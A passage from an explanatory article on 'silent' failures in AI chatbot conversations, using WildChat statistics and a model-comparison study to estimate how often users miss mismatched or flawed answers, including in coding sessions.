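One common type is the "silent mismatch", in which the model pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that neither points out the difference. This was especially associated with creative writing. For example, someone who gets a competent wedding speech in the wrong tone may just rewrite it.

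The 79% is a poor estimate of how often users overlook failures. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to complain in the log. Some may have noticed the problem and left. Among conversations with more than one user message, about half of the failures were invisible. The failure judgments also came from a model, Claude. GPT-5.4's judgments matched Claude's 94% of the time, but both models worked from the same list of signs, and their judgments matched less often when they read the conversations directly.

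Newer models fail much less often. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write new answers. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. When requests were vague, the original models answered without asking for a needed clarification in 39.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The requests were the same, so all of that improvement came from the model.

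Silent failures could raise or lower the 15% from the coding study. If half of all breakdowns in coding sessions go unmentioned, as in the longer WildChat conversations, and 40% of those began with a gap in the request, the overall share would be about 28%. If only 5% did, it would be about 10%. The lower share is plausible because users often fail to notice confident factual errors, which have nothing to do with how they wrote the request. But users are also unlikely to notice that a result lacks a requirement they never thought of, which would push the share up.

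Coding logs probably show a larger share of failures than chats do, because software had the strongest association with visible failure of the ten most common subjects in WildChat. Developers notice and complain when a program crashes or a test fails. But a program can run and pass its tests while violating an unstated requirement, such as keeping customers' addresses out of a log file.
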